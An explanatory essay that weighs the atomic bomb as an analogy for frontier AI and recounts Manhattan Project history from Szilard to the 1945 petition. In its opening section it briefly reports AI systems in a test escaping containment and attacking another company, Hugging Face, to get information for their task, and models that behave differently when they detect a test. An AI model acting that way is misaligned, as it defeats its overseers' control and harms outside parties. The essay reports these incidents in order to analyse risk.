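# The atomic bomb as a historical analogy for frontier AI

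## The comparison and the terms it uses

On 30 June 2026 John Ratcliffe, director of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), told an audience from government and industry in Washington that the capabilities of the newest AI models were "akin to digital nuclear weapons". The comparison takes up one sentence of the published text, Ratcliffe (2026), *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, which is mostly about how the CIA buys and organises its technology. Eighteen days before the speech, the US government had placed an export control on the two most powerful models of Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, which forced the company to cut off access to them. The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons* described the remark as a tacit defence of that policy.

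The comparison is older than the speech. Elon Musk has called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, often points to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, when asked how to regulate AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, tells employees to read Richard Rhodes' history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. All three examples appear in Digi24's *Norocul se poate epuiza* ("Luck can run out"), a Romanian summary of an article in the journal Foreign Affairs. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended acquiring advanced AI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks the nuclear comparison has prevailed over some fifty others, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials.

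People who use it are making at least one of three claims.

One use of the comparison concerns coercion, getting another party to act by threatening harm. On this view, a large enough lead in AI would change what states can force each other to do, as many people expected the bomb to do when only the United States had it. The strong version involves superintelligence, AI that exceeds the best humans in every intellectual field. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* cites a report that likens a country that alone has superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Writers on AI call a lead of that size, which would let its holder impose its will on all rivals, a decisive strategic advantage.

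Another claim is that dangerous systems escape the control of careful people. Nuclear history includes accidents and false alarms, and AI has now had incidents too. Gibbons, writing in War on the Rocks, recounts a July 2026 test at OpenAI in which AI systems got out of the closed computing environment meant to hold them and attacked another company, Hugging Face, to get information they needed for their task. Keeping a system inside such an environment is called containment.

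The last claim is that the scientists who build a powerful technology do not decide on its use. Physicists built the bomb, and the president and the army used it. The evidence from AI is less clear. Anthropic lost a contract with the US defence department because it would not give way over autonomous weapons and surveillance, which could show either how little say developers have or how much. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* draws the opposite lesson from the Manhattan Project, that scientists have considerable influence and therefore considerable responsibility.

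Some of these claims could be true and others false, so evidence for one is not evidence for the comparison as a whole. For example, a lead in AI might turn out to be useless for coercion while test systems keep escaping, or it might be useful for coercion after the escapes have stopped. Part of *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) discusses whether to put AI inside nuclear command systems, which is a different subject.

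### Fission, fusion and the Manhattan Project

When a nucleus of uranium-235 absorbs a neutron, it can split into two lighter nuclei, a process called fission. One fission releases tens of millions of times as much energy as burning one carbon atom, along with two or three neutrons. If those neutrons split other nuclei, which release more neutrons, the result is a chain reaction.

The course of the chain reaction depends on *k*, the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another fission. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. At exactly 1 it runs steadily, as in a power reactor. Above 1 it grows exponentially, so that one fission leads to *k*ⁿ fissions after *n* generations. If *k* is 2, one fission becomes about 10²⁴ after 80 generations, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium-235. Each generation lasts around ten billionths of a second, so all 80 take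 less than a millionth of a second, and the energy is released as an explosion.

Neutrons that escape through the surface of the metal don't split any atoms. A small lump loses too many neutrons to keep the reaction going because it has a lot of surface for its volume. The critical mass is the smallest amount that keeps enough neutrons inside to sustain the reaction. It is about 50 kilograms for a bare sphere of uranium-235 and about 10 for plutonium-239. Designers can use less if they compress the metal or surround it with a material that reflects neutrons back. The Nagasaki bomb held about six kilograms of plutonium. A bomb has to keep its material below the critical point until firing and then bring it together very fast, because a reaction that starts too early blows the metal apart before much of it has split.

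The hard part of building an atomic bomb is getting the fissile material, mainly uranium-235 or plutonium-239. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. The two are chemically the same and differ in mass by little more than 1 per cent, so ordinary chemical processes cannot separate them. In the 1940s, separating them took factories so large that few countries could have built them. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so it has to be made in a reactor, where uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and then extracted from intensely radioactive fuel. Once the material is available, one of the two early bomb designs is crude. A gun fires one piece of uranium into another, and the designers were so sure this would work that they did not test it before Hiroshima.

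A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusion, the joining of heavy forms of hydrogen into helium. In a weapon, only a fission explosion supplies the temperatures fusion needs, so every hydrogen bomb contains a fission bomb as its trigger. Fission and hydrogen bombs differ mainly in scale. A large amount of fissile material is hard to keep safely below the critical point, which limits the size of a fission bomb, but fusion fuel has no critical mass, so a designer can keep adding more. The Hiroshima bomb exploded with the force of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT. The first full-scale hydrogen device, which the United States set off in November 1952, reached about 10 million tonnes.

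The Manhattan Project was the US programme, with British and Canadian participation, that produced the first fission bombs. The Army Corps of Engineers set it up in August 1942, General Leslie Groves took command that September, and a civilian commission took over its plants at the start of 1947. It had three main sites. Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, Hanford in Washington State made plutonium, and Los Alamos in New Mexico, under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, designed the weapons. The project cost about $2 billion. Oak Ridge and Hanford accounted for more than 80 per cent of that, and Los Alamos, the site most people picture, for about 4 per cent.

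The Los Alamos laboratory tested a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. US aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August. The Nautilus article *AI Engineers Are Having Their Oppenheimer “Destroyer of Worlds” Moment* opens with the July test, then turns to AI researchers who say publicly that their field could kill everyone.

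### Frontier models, weights and agents

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with companies' work on the next ones. A list of frontier models goes out of date within months. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also defines the term by capability and sets no threshold for model size or computing power, but it includes systems that lead in one specialised domain.

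A model of this kind is a neural network, a large set of simple processing units arranged in layers. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. An algorithm sets the weights, not the developers. Developers run the network on enormous quantities of text, images and other data, and whenever its output is wrong, the algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers later refine the model, partly by reinforcement learning, in which they score its outputs and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

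Training a frontier model is expensive, and it produces a file containing the model's weights. Anyone who copies the file has the model and needs only enough chips to run it. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". Others keep the weights on their own machines and sell access to the model over the internet.

A model by itself turns an input into an output. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a memory and a computer it can operate, and to software that lets it plan and carry out many steps with little human involvement. The difference matters for the control claim because an agent can log in to computer systems as well as give bad advice.

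Ordinary software follows the instructions its programmers wrote, so when it goes wrong someone can in principle find the faulty line. A frontier model's behaviour results from training, and no line of code specifies how it should treat a request. Its developers choose the data, the training method and the scoring. The scoring only approximates what they want, and a model can score well in ways they did not intend.

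So they test, but a test covers only a sample of situations, and conditions in use differ from conditions in the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models increasingly identify some tasks as tests and behave differently in them than they would in real use, and that a red team, a group whose job is to find weaknesses, may miss some. The Modern War Institute article argues that nuclear security is a matter of controlling people, through locks and chains of command, whereas AI safety also means controlling a system that might outwit its makers.

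Private companies build almost all of these models. The leading companies in the United States are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google; those in China include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Governments are customers and, since June 2026, have sometimes controlled who gets access. The Straits Times reported that, in the same month as the export control on Anthropic's models, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group and let the US government vet each recipient.

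### Deterrence, compellence and second strike

Coercion has two forms, and arguments about the bomb go wrong when they confuse them. One is deterrence, a threat meant to stop someone from doing something they have not yet done. A shop practises deterrence when it posts a sign saying it will prosecute thieves. The United States did the same during the Cold War when it threatened to answer a Soviet invasion of Western Europe with nuclear weapons.

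Compellence, a term the economist Thomas Schelling coined in the 1960s, is the use of a threat to make someone change what they are doing or give something up. A landlord uses it when telling a tenant to pay overdue rent by Friday or face eviction. In October 1962, President Kennedy used it to get the Soviet Union to remove its nuclear missiles from Cuba. He blockaded the island and signalled to Moscow that the United States would attack if the missiles stayed. The Soviet Union removed them, but it also received a public promise that the United States would not invade Cuba and a secret promise that it would remove American missiles from Turkey.

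Compellence looks harder than deterrence. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, and the target complies by doing nothing, so it loses no face. A compellent threat needs a deadline, and the target has to give in visibly. The target also has to believe that giving in will end the matter, even though the threatener could return with a new demand. Scholars still dispute how much nuclear weapons help with compellence. The distinction matters for AI because a decisive strategic advantage would have to include the power to compel. A state that could only deter others with its AI would be safer than before, but it could not force them to act.

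Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Submarines usually provide it, because an attacker cannot destroy them without finding them. A state without this capability has reason to fire first in a crisis, before it loses its weapons, and its opponent has reason to fire first to destroy them. When both sides have it, neither gains by attacking first. According to the Modern War Institute article, very advanced AI might track submarines well enough to undermine second-strike capability, but it might equally help to hide them.

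### How an argument from analogy works

To argue from analogy is to note that a new case shares some features with a familiar one and infer that it also has a further feature of the familiar case. The inference is only as good as the causal link between the shared features and the further one, however many features the cases share.

Suppose two neighbours own the same model of car in the same shade of red, and one car's brakes fail. The other neighbour should worry because the same factory fitted the same brakes to both cars, not because the cars are the same colour.

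*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 studies, found that researchers usually justify the comparison by saying that both technologies came out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and matter strategically. These similarities are fair, but they don't show that AI developers will lose control over how their work is used, as the physicists of 1945 did. The physicists lost the decision on the bomb in large part because the government paid for the project, owned everything it made and ran it under military secrecy in wartime. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* treats the two undertakings as opposites in this respect, since Washington started the Manhattan Project and oversaw it throughout. AI developers could still lose control over use, but something else would have to cause it, such as an export control or the terms of a defence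 contract. Claims about coercion and control failures also need a cause that exists in the AI case.

Even a careful analysis of causes is limited because there is only one nuclear history. Nobody can rerun 1945 with a different president, or the Cuban crisis with a different submarine captain, and see how often it ends the same way. Historians can compare crises and political scientists can count them, but the crises all happened in the same world, and earlier ones influenced later ones. The record also comes only from survivors, since few people would be left to write a history in which deterrence had failed completely.

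*This AI Panic Is Nothing New*, in The Nation, recounts that days after Hiroshima the magazine's editor, Freda Kirchwey, argued that the end of humanity was a matter of time unless a truly powerful international body took charge of the bomb. No such body exists, and there has been no nuclear war since. The record does not show whether Kirchwey was wrong or the world has been lucky for 81 years.

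## 1933–1945: physicists start the bomb project and lose the decision on its use

### Szilard's patent and the attempt to stop publication

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin after Hitler took power, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933. Nobody yet knew that uranium could split, but Szilard reasoned that an element that released two neutrons for each one it absorbed would sustain such a reaction. He applied for a patent in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty in 1936, because the law let the government keep weapons patents secret.

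It isn't clear what Szilard wanted the patent to do. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) treats it as an attempt at control, since a patent was the only way a scientist could then restrict how others used his work. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, thinks Szilard was trying to interest British officials enough to fund research, but he failed. Wellerstein has some sympathy for the officials, because the patent depended on a nuclear process that no one had observed, and Szilard planned to start looking for it around iridium, about fifteen places before uranium in the periodic table.

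Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, chemists in Berlin, split uranium in December 1938. Szilard, by then in New York, heard the news in January and saw that a chain reaction would depend on whether a splitting nucleus released neutrons, and how many. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep quiet about the possibility. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later explained that both of them wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the danger was real and taking precautions.

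In March 1939 the Columbia group found that each fission released about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction look just about possible. German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia as the physicists were writing up the result. Szilard and several other refugee physicists, among them Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner, now worked out a plan for keeping such results secret. Physicists would still send papers to journals to prove who had been first, but the editors would hold them back, and laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Fermi disliked the idea but accepted the majority's decision. The editor of the *Physical Review* and several American laboratories joined, two prominent British physicists promised support, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along with the plan although he doubted it would work.

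The scheme also depended on Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was doing the same experiments, and he refused to join. Weart reconstructs the reasons from interviews and letters. Joliot-Curie believed in open science, and he expected competitors to publish first if he waited. His team wanted money to develop nuclear power and needed discoveries to get it. They knew of the scheme only through two refugees with no standing at Columbia, and a mistaken American press release had convinced them that the main result was already out. They also thought that a bomb would take tons of natural uranium and so was many years off. On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to write to their governments, and official research began in both countries.

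Weart thinks the scheme almost succeeded, which seems generous. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), which takes most of its history from Rhodes, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and J. Robert Oppenheimer all thought of the chain reaction independently within about a week of one another, once they knew about fission. A pact might have delayed the first government programmes by some months, but too many people could work out the idea for themselves.

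Physicists did manage to censor themselves a year later. In June 1940 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin began persuading journal editors to send him papers on fission, and a committee of physicists decided which to withhold. The government did not help, having told Szilard that spring that the scientists should organize the censorship themselves. Szilard had already persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper describing the easiest route to a bomb. In it, Turner predicted that a reactor would turn uranium-238 into a new element, now known as plutonium, that could itself undergo fission.

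### The graphite measurement and the German programme

Columbia also withheld a measurement of graphite in 1940, and for decades people credited that secrecy with helping to stop a German bomb.

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons while absorbing hardly any of them, because slow neutrons are far more likely to split uranium-235. The practical choices were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which is water made with a heavier form of hydrogen. Industry made graphite by the ton, but the world's main heavy water plant, in Norway, produced very little. The choice mattered for weapons because a working reactor offered a way to make a bomb without separating uranium-235.

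Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found in the spring of 1940 that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist responsible for the group, took Szilard's side. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen did a similar experiment in Heidelberg. They let neutrons spread through a sphere of graphite bricks and measured the diffusion length *L*, which reflects how far neutrons get before something absorbs them. A long *L* means weak absorption. The absorption cross-section, which expresses how likely a nucleus is to capture a neutron, follows from

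σₐ = 1 / (3*N*²σₛ*L*²)

where *N* is the number of atoms in a given volume and σₛ is the cross-section for scattering, in which a neutron bounces off a nucleus. Bothe's *L* of about 36 centimetres gave 9.2 millibarns for the graphite (a millibarn is a unit of area) and, once he had subtracted the impurities he knew of, 7.5 for the carbon itself. Karl-Heinz Höcker, another physicist in the German programme, had calculated that a reactor could tolerate 7.8 at most. Bothe advised against graphite. The Germans depended on heavy water from then on, and the Allies repeatedly sabotaged the Norwegian plant.

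In the older account, Bothe's measurement was a blunder that Fermi's figure would have exposed. *Piles of piles* (2020) includes a version in which Bothe got about 35 centimetres when the correct value was about 50. Weart wrote that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) reworked the wartime data in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* and rejected that story. Bothe's number was too high mainly because he used a value for scattering that was about a fifth too low, and Fermi used the same value. With the modern value, Bothe's graphite still comes out worse, at 7.7 millibarns, against 4.1 to 5.5 for the American graphites of 1942 and about 3.2 for pure carbon. It contained about seven atoms of boron per million, and boron absorbs neutrons very strongly. Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen detected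 the boron within months. The German army knew of it when it reviewed the programme in February 1942, and its reviewers judged that purer carbon was practically impossible to produce.

American firms overcame the same problem with an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, hotter furnaces and the highest priority rating in the war economy. Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke in January 1940 and was short of coke even for steelmaking.

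If Park and colleagues are right, a German physicist who read Fermi's figure in 1940 would have learned that pure carbon works but would still have had none. However, a manager at Siemens, which made Bothe's graphite, claimed in 1947 that the firm could have supplied a small quantity of purer material in 1940, and an encouraging American result might have led someone to ask for it. But Ord notes that Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and nobody in Germany appears to have noticed. Given what Szilard knew, the figure was probably worth keeping secret, though doing so probably made little difference.

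### The Einstein letter and the British report

Szilard also tried to get the US government's attention. In the summer of 1939 he and Wigner visited Albert Einstein on Long Island. Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August, that Szilard had largely drafted. The letter warned of extremely powerful bombs, asked for regular contact between the administration and the physicists, and noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines. Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, delivered it in October. Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, a government physicist, and the committee's first grant was $6,000.

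Popular accounts treat the letter as the origin of the Manhattan Project. Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, for instance, says it eventually led to the project. Wellerstein doubts that the letter had any effect on when the bomb was built. By Ord's figures, the United States spent about $15 million in the three years after the letter and more than a hundred times as much in the next three, so some later event must have caused the increase.

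The project grew out of a British report, and the physicists who started it were mostly not the ones in the famous story. In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb of nearly pure uranium-235 would need pounds of the metal, not tons. Britain's MAUD committee reported in July 1941 that such a bomb was practicable. The report went to Briggs, who filed it away without showing it to the American scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist on the British side, flew over to find out why nobody had replied, and he convinced Ernest Lawrence, the most influential experimental physicist in California. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran American war research, took the case to Roosevelt that October.

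Katja Grace examined this record for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that studies the risks of advanced AI. People worried about AI had cited Szilard as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology years ahead and made it less dangerous, and Grace wanted to know whether that was true. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), Szilard's predictions were good, but the patent neither kept the idea from rivals nor interested the military. The secrecy campaign probably slowed the German project "in expectation", but the Germans were far behind for unrelated reasons. The committee that came out of Einstein's letter does not seem to have caused the later acceleration.

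A modest lesson for AI is that someone can be right well in advance about what is coming and still have little effect on it. Szilard's efforts had their clearest lasting effect on institutions, and that effect was mixed. Hatz reports Grace's view that the campaign probably helped bring about later censorship and made physicists more aware of what their work could do. Wellerstein agrees and traces how censorship began with individuals censoring themselves, then passed to journals, a civilian agency and, from 1942, the army.

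### Soviet espionage at Los Alamos

The army's secrecy kept the project from the American public and most of Congress, but not from the Soviet Union. In 1942 a Soviet physicist noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing in the journals and correctly concluded that they were working on a bomb. By then Soviet intelligence already had a summary of the MAUD report. John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, had passed it on in September 1941, about when the American scientists first saw the report.

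Several Soviet sources worked inside Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who arrived with the British mission in August 1944, handed over a detailed description of the implosion bomb, the design used at Nagasaki. Theodore Hall, a physicist who was 19 in October 1944, also described it. David Greenglass, a machinist, supplied information on the explosive lenses that squeeze the plutonium. Historians identified another source, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet bomb programme, recorded that one delivery of intelligence in 1944 came to about 3,000 pages. According to Ord, money was rarely the motive. The Soviet Union was then an ally, and recruiters had more success appealing to the good of the world.

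Soviet analysts also read what the Americans published. Days after Nagasaki, the US government released an official history, the Smyth Report, to define what scientists could discuss. The first edition had a sentence on reactor poisoning, in which a by-product of fission absorbs neutrons and shuts a reactor down. Censors cut that sentence from the second edition. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line, found the missing sentence and realised that it mattered.

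All this saved the Soviet programme an estimated one to two years. Ord applies the lesson to a proposal that developers first make AI more powerful and then, just before it reaches general human ability, pause to work out how to control it. A developer could only do this if it had a long enough lead over its rivals. Ord argues that even a company with security as tight as Los Alamos would see its key ideas leak within roughly two months to two years, leaving it almost no lead, so safety research has to go on while AI is being made more powerful. He gives some weight to the objection that Soviet success depended on unusual conditions, above all the large number of sympathetic communists, but he still expects spying to work.

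The argument looks sound, and for frontier AI the delay could be shorter than he assumed, because a spy who copies a model's weights has the finished model at once. Soviet scientists knew in 1945 how the Nagasaki bomb worked, but they had to find uranium and build reactors before they could test a copy in August 1949.

In *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks that secrecy about general information did nothing to prevent the arms race, but that secrecy about details such as implosion would have been useful if it had held.

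### Money, compartments and the end of the German threat

The physicists gave up most of their say over policy between 1941 and 1943, before a bomb existed. In October 1941, Bush told Roosevelt that British scientists advised their government on how to use the weapon. Roosevelt did not want that, and reserved policy to himself and a handful of others, including Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, and General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff. The only members of the group with scientific backgrounds were Bush and James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard. Bush then told the physicists not to discuss policy. Ord calls this a large mistake because the scientists had thought about the consequences for much longer than the politicians had.

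The physicists lost control of the bomb project because only a government could pay for it. In 1939 Szilard borrowed $2,000 from a friend to rent the radium for his neutron experiment. In 1944 the project employed about 125,000 people and took 0.4 per cent of US annual output. The government also bought the rights to Szilard's inventions in 1943, for about $15,000.

General Groves ran the project on the rule that people should know only what their own jobs required. In an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, he recalls Conant warning him that Szilard wanted the whole project "turned over to the scientists". Groves tried to have Szilard locked up as a security risk, but Stimson refused. In *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, Szilard (1944) complained that the administrators' attitude had "crippled" the work from the start. That March he gave Arthur Compton, the physicist who directed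 the Chicago laboratory, the example of a colleague who had declined to test a possible reactor coolant because orders from above were to put all effort into water cooling.

Compartmentalisation also kept physicists in Chicago from finding out what the government planned to do with the bomb or how the war with Japan was going, and they could not legally ask anyone outside the project. Szilard, who had campaigned for secrecy harder than anyone, now spent much of his time complaining about it. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose study Hatz reviews, argue that this kind of secrecy can badly damage an organisation's ability to deliberate.

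Most of the refugees had joined because of Germany. Frisch and Peierls had proposed the bomb as a deterrent in case Hitler got one, and wrote that Britain might find it unsuitable for its own use because it would kill so many civilians. But as early as May 1943, the small committee that supervised Groves discussed where to drop the first bomb and favoured the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific. According to the minutes, one reason for choosing Japan was that the Germans would learn more than the Japanese from a bomb that failed to explode.

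In November 1944, American investigators following the army into Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany had no bomb and no prospect of one. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British mission at Los Alamos, left the project that December. He later said that he had joined only to deter Hitler, and that Groves had remarked over dinner months before he left that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Rotblat is usually described as the one scientist who resigned on moral grounds. On the blog Restricted Data, Wellerstein cautions that the story is more complicated, because Rotblat first told it publicly in 1985 and said then that he had left out personal matters. When he left Los Alamos, his wife was missing in occupied Poland.

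Nearly everyone else stayed. Some hoped to shorten the war with Japan, and after years of effort, many wanted to see whether the bomb would work. Two weeks before Germany surrendered, Groves (1945) described the bomb's purpose in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* as winning "the present war more quickly" and keeping the American lead afterwards.

### Bohr's meeting with Churchill

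Bohr appealed to the heads of government instead. He had escaped from Denmark in 1943 and visited Los Alamos that winter. He became convinced that the United States and Britain should tell Stalin about the bomb before using it, while the three countries were still allies. If the Soviet Union found out afterwards, he thought, it would race to build its own. Roosevelt heard of the idea through a mutual friend and seemed open to it, and Bohr took it to London.

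Bohr saw Churchill on 16 May 1944 for about half an hour. Churchill spent much of the time arguing with his own scientific adviser, and Bohr, who spoke quietly and at length, never properly made his case. As he was leaving, Bohr asked if he could send a memorandum. Churchill replied that he would be honoured to have a letter but hoped it would not be about politics. Roosevelt was charming to Bohr in August, but in September he and Churchill signed a note at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's house in New York State, that rejected any disclosure and called for inquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing, particularly to the Russians.

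Ord assumes that Bohr had persuaded Roosevelt and that Churchill blocked the plan. The Hyde Park note makes that doubtful, because Roosevelt signed it too. Ord's claim that the plan would have given up little is better supported, since Soviet agents were already supplying what Bohr wanted to reveal. Nobody knows whether Stalin would have responded to candour. But Bohr was the most respected physicist in the world after Einstein and had personal access to both leaders, and the only result was an order to investigate him.

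### The Interim Committee and its scientific panel

In May 1945 Stimson set up the Interim Committee to advise President Truman, who had taken office in April. Its official task, as the Nuclear Museum's *The Interim Committee* (2014) explains, was to study wartime controls, publicity and the organisation of atomic energy after the war. This did not formally include whether to use the bomb on Japan. Three of the committee's eight members were scientists or engineers: Bush, Conant and the physicist Karl Compton, Arthur's brother. The committee also had a scientific panel, made up of Arthur Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and Oppenheimer.

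The panel joined the committee for its meeting on 31 May. According to the minutes, General Marshall suggested inviting two Russian scientists to watch the first test. James Byrnes, Truman's representative, talked the others out of it. The idea of demonstrating the bomb to the Japanese before using it on a city came up over lunch, and Lawrence usually gets the credit for raising it. According to a history on the website of OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, the others feared that the bomb might be a dud, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and that a warning would take away the bomb's shock value.

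After lunch Stimson concluded, with general agreement, that the United States should give no warning, should not concentrate on a civilian area, and should make a deep psychological impression on as many inhabitants as possible. Conant suggested targeting a vital war plant with many workers and "closely surrounded by workers' houses". A bomb on such a plant could hardly have avoided a civilian area. The minutes also record that Groves complained of undesirable scientists, men of doubtful discretion and uncertain loyalty. The committee agreed that they could not be dismissed until after the test or the bomb's use.

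The committee then asked its panel to reconsider a demonstration. Stimson reported the recommendation to Truman on 6 June, ten days before the panel answered. Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, acknowledged that their fellow scientists were divided, and concluded that they could "see no acceptable alternative to direct military use." They added that as scientists they had "no proprietary rights" in atomic energy and no special competence in the political and military problems it raised.

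Oppenheimer said at his security hearing in 1954 that when the panel gave its advice on using the bomb, its members "didn't know beans" about the military situation in Japan, including whether an invasion was really inevitable. Historians still argue over whether the bomb forced the surrender.

Their memorandum also said, in a condition people tend to forget, that before using the bomb the United States should tell Russia, France and China about it and invite suggestions for co-operation. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, on 21 June the committee backed the panel on using the bomb but reduced the condition to a mention by Truman at the coming conference near Berlin. There Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force, but did not say that it was atomic.

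### The Franck Report, the poll and the petition

The organised opposition came from Chicago, where the laboratory had finished most of its work on reactors and people had time to think. In June a committee of seven, including Szilard and led by James Franck, a German refugee and Nobel laureate, wrote a report on the bomb's political consequences. The committee argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly for more than a few years, because the basic science was known everywhere. Safety would therefore depend on an international agreement, and the committee warned that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for one. It proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The members claimed no authority on policy, much as Oppenheimer's panel did a few days later, but concluded that they had a duty to speak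 because they were among the few citizens who knew of a grave danger.

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. Stimson was not available, so Franck left it with an aide. Arthur Compton attached a note objecting that the report ignored the lives the bomb might save. Nobody has established whether Stimson read the report.

On 12 July Farrington Daniels, the laboratory's new director, polled 150 of its scientists at Compton's request. They chose among five options.

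| What the United States should do | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would bring surrender soonest at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
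| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it as secret as possible and not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The poll is less decisive than it looks because the winning option, a "military demonstration in Japan", could mean a blast over an empty bay or the bombing of a naval base. Some of the 69 people who chose it may have thought that one bomb on a military city, followed by an offer of terms, was what they had voted for. Still, 72 per cent wanted some kind of demonstration and another chance for Japan to surrender before full use, and only 15 per cent chose to leave the method to military judgement.

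Szilard had meanwhile gone to the White House in May, where Truman's staff sent him on to Byrnes in South Carolina. Byrnes told him that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. In July Szilard drafted a petition that opposed using the bomb more flatly than the final version, which he softened to get more signatures. The final version, dated 17 July, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibility. Seventy people signed, including Szilard. At Los Alamos Oppenheimer would not let the petition circulate. Teller, who had helped Szilard alert the government in 1939, wrote back that happening to have developed such a weapon did not give the scientists a voice in its use. Employees of AI companies have sent their managers letters comparable to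 Szilard's petition.

Szilard sent the petition through official channels because mailing a secret document to the president would have been a crime. He gave it to Compton, who forwarded it with the poll on 24 July to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy. Nichols sent it to Groves the next day, when the army also issued the order to drop the first bomb as soon as weather allowed after about 3 August. Groves held the petition until 1 August and then passed it to Stimson's office, which filed it. Truman was still abroad and never saw it. Ord says the petition went through Byrnes, but he seems to be confusing it with the visit in May.

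### Whether the decision was ever theirs

The physicists seem never to have controlled the decision to use the bomb. Roosevelt took policy decisions away from them in 1941, when the United States had almost no fissile material. The only outsider with a formal veto was the British government, under a 1943 agreement. According to the minutes of the Combined Policy Committee (1945), a British field marshal gave consent on 4 July 1945. Groves later described even Truman's part as a decision not to interfere with plans already under way.

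The scientists were divided over using the bomb, and the physicists who lost the argument in 1945 lost it partly to other physicists. Conant proposed the kind of target. The summary of the Target Committee (1945) shows that the officers and scientists choosing cities, including the mathematician John von Neumann, met in Oppenheimer's office in May. The four-man panel endorsed military use. Holding high office did not help a dissenter much either. Ralph Bard, the Navy's under-secretary and a full member of the Interim Committee, wrote on 27 June that the United States should warn Japan first, but his objection did not change the decision.

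However, the scientists did have real influence early on. Officials believed them about the physics. Barak is struck that the government approved a vast project largely on pen-and-paper calculations. It even left the physicists to settle whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. In 1939 and 1940 only they knew that a bomb might be possible, and they chose to tell governments. Neither Einstein, in his letter, nor Frisch and Peierls, in their memorandum, asked for a say in how the weapon would be used, though that might have been the only time when asking could have worked.

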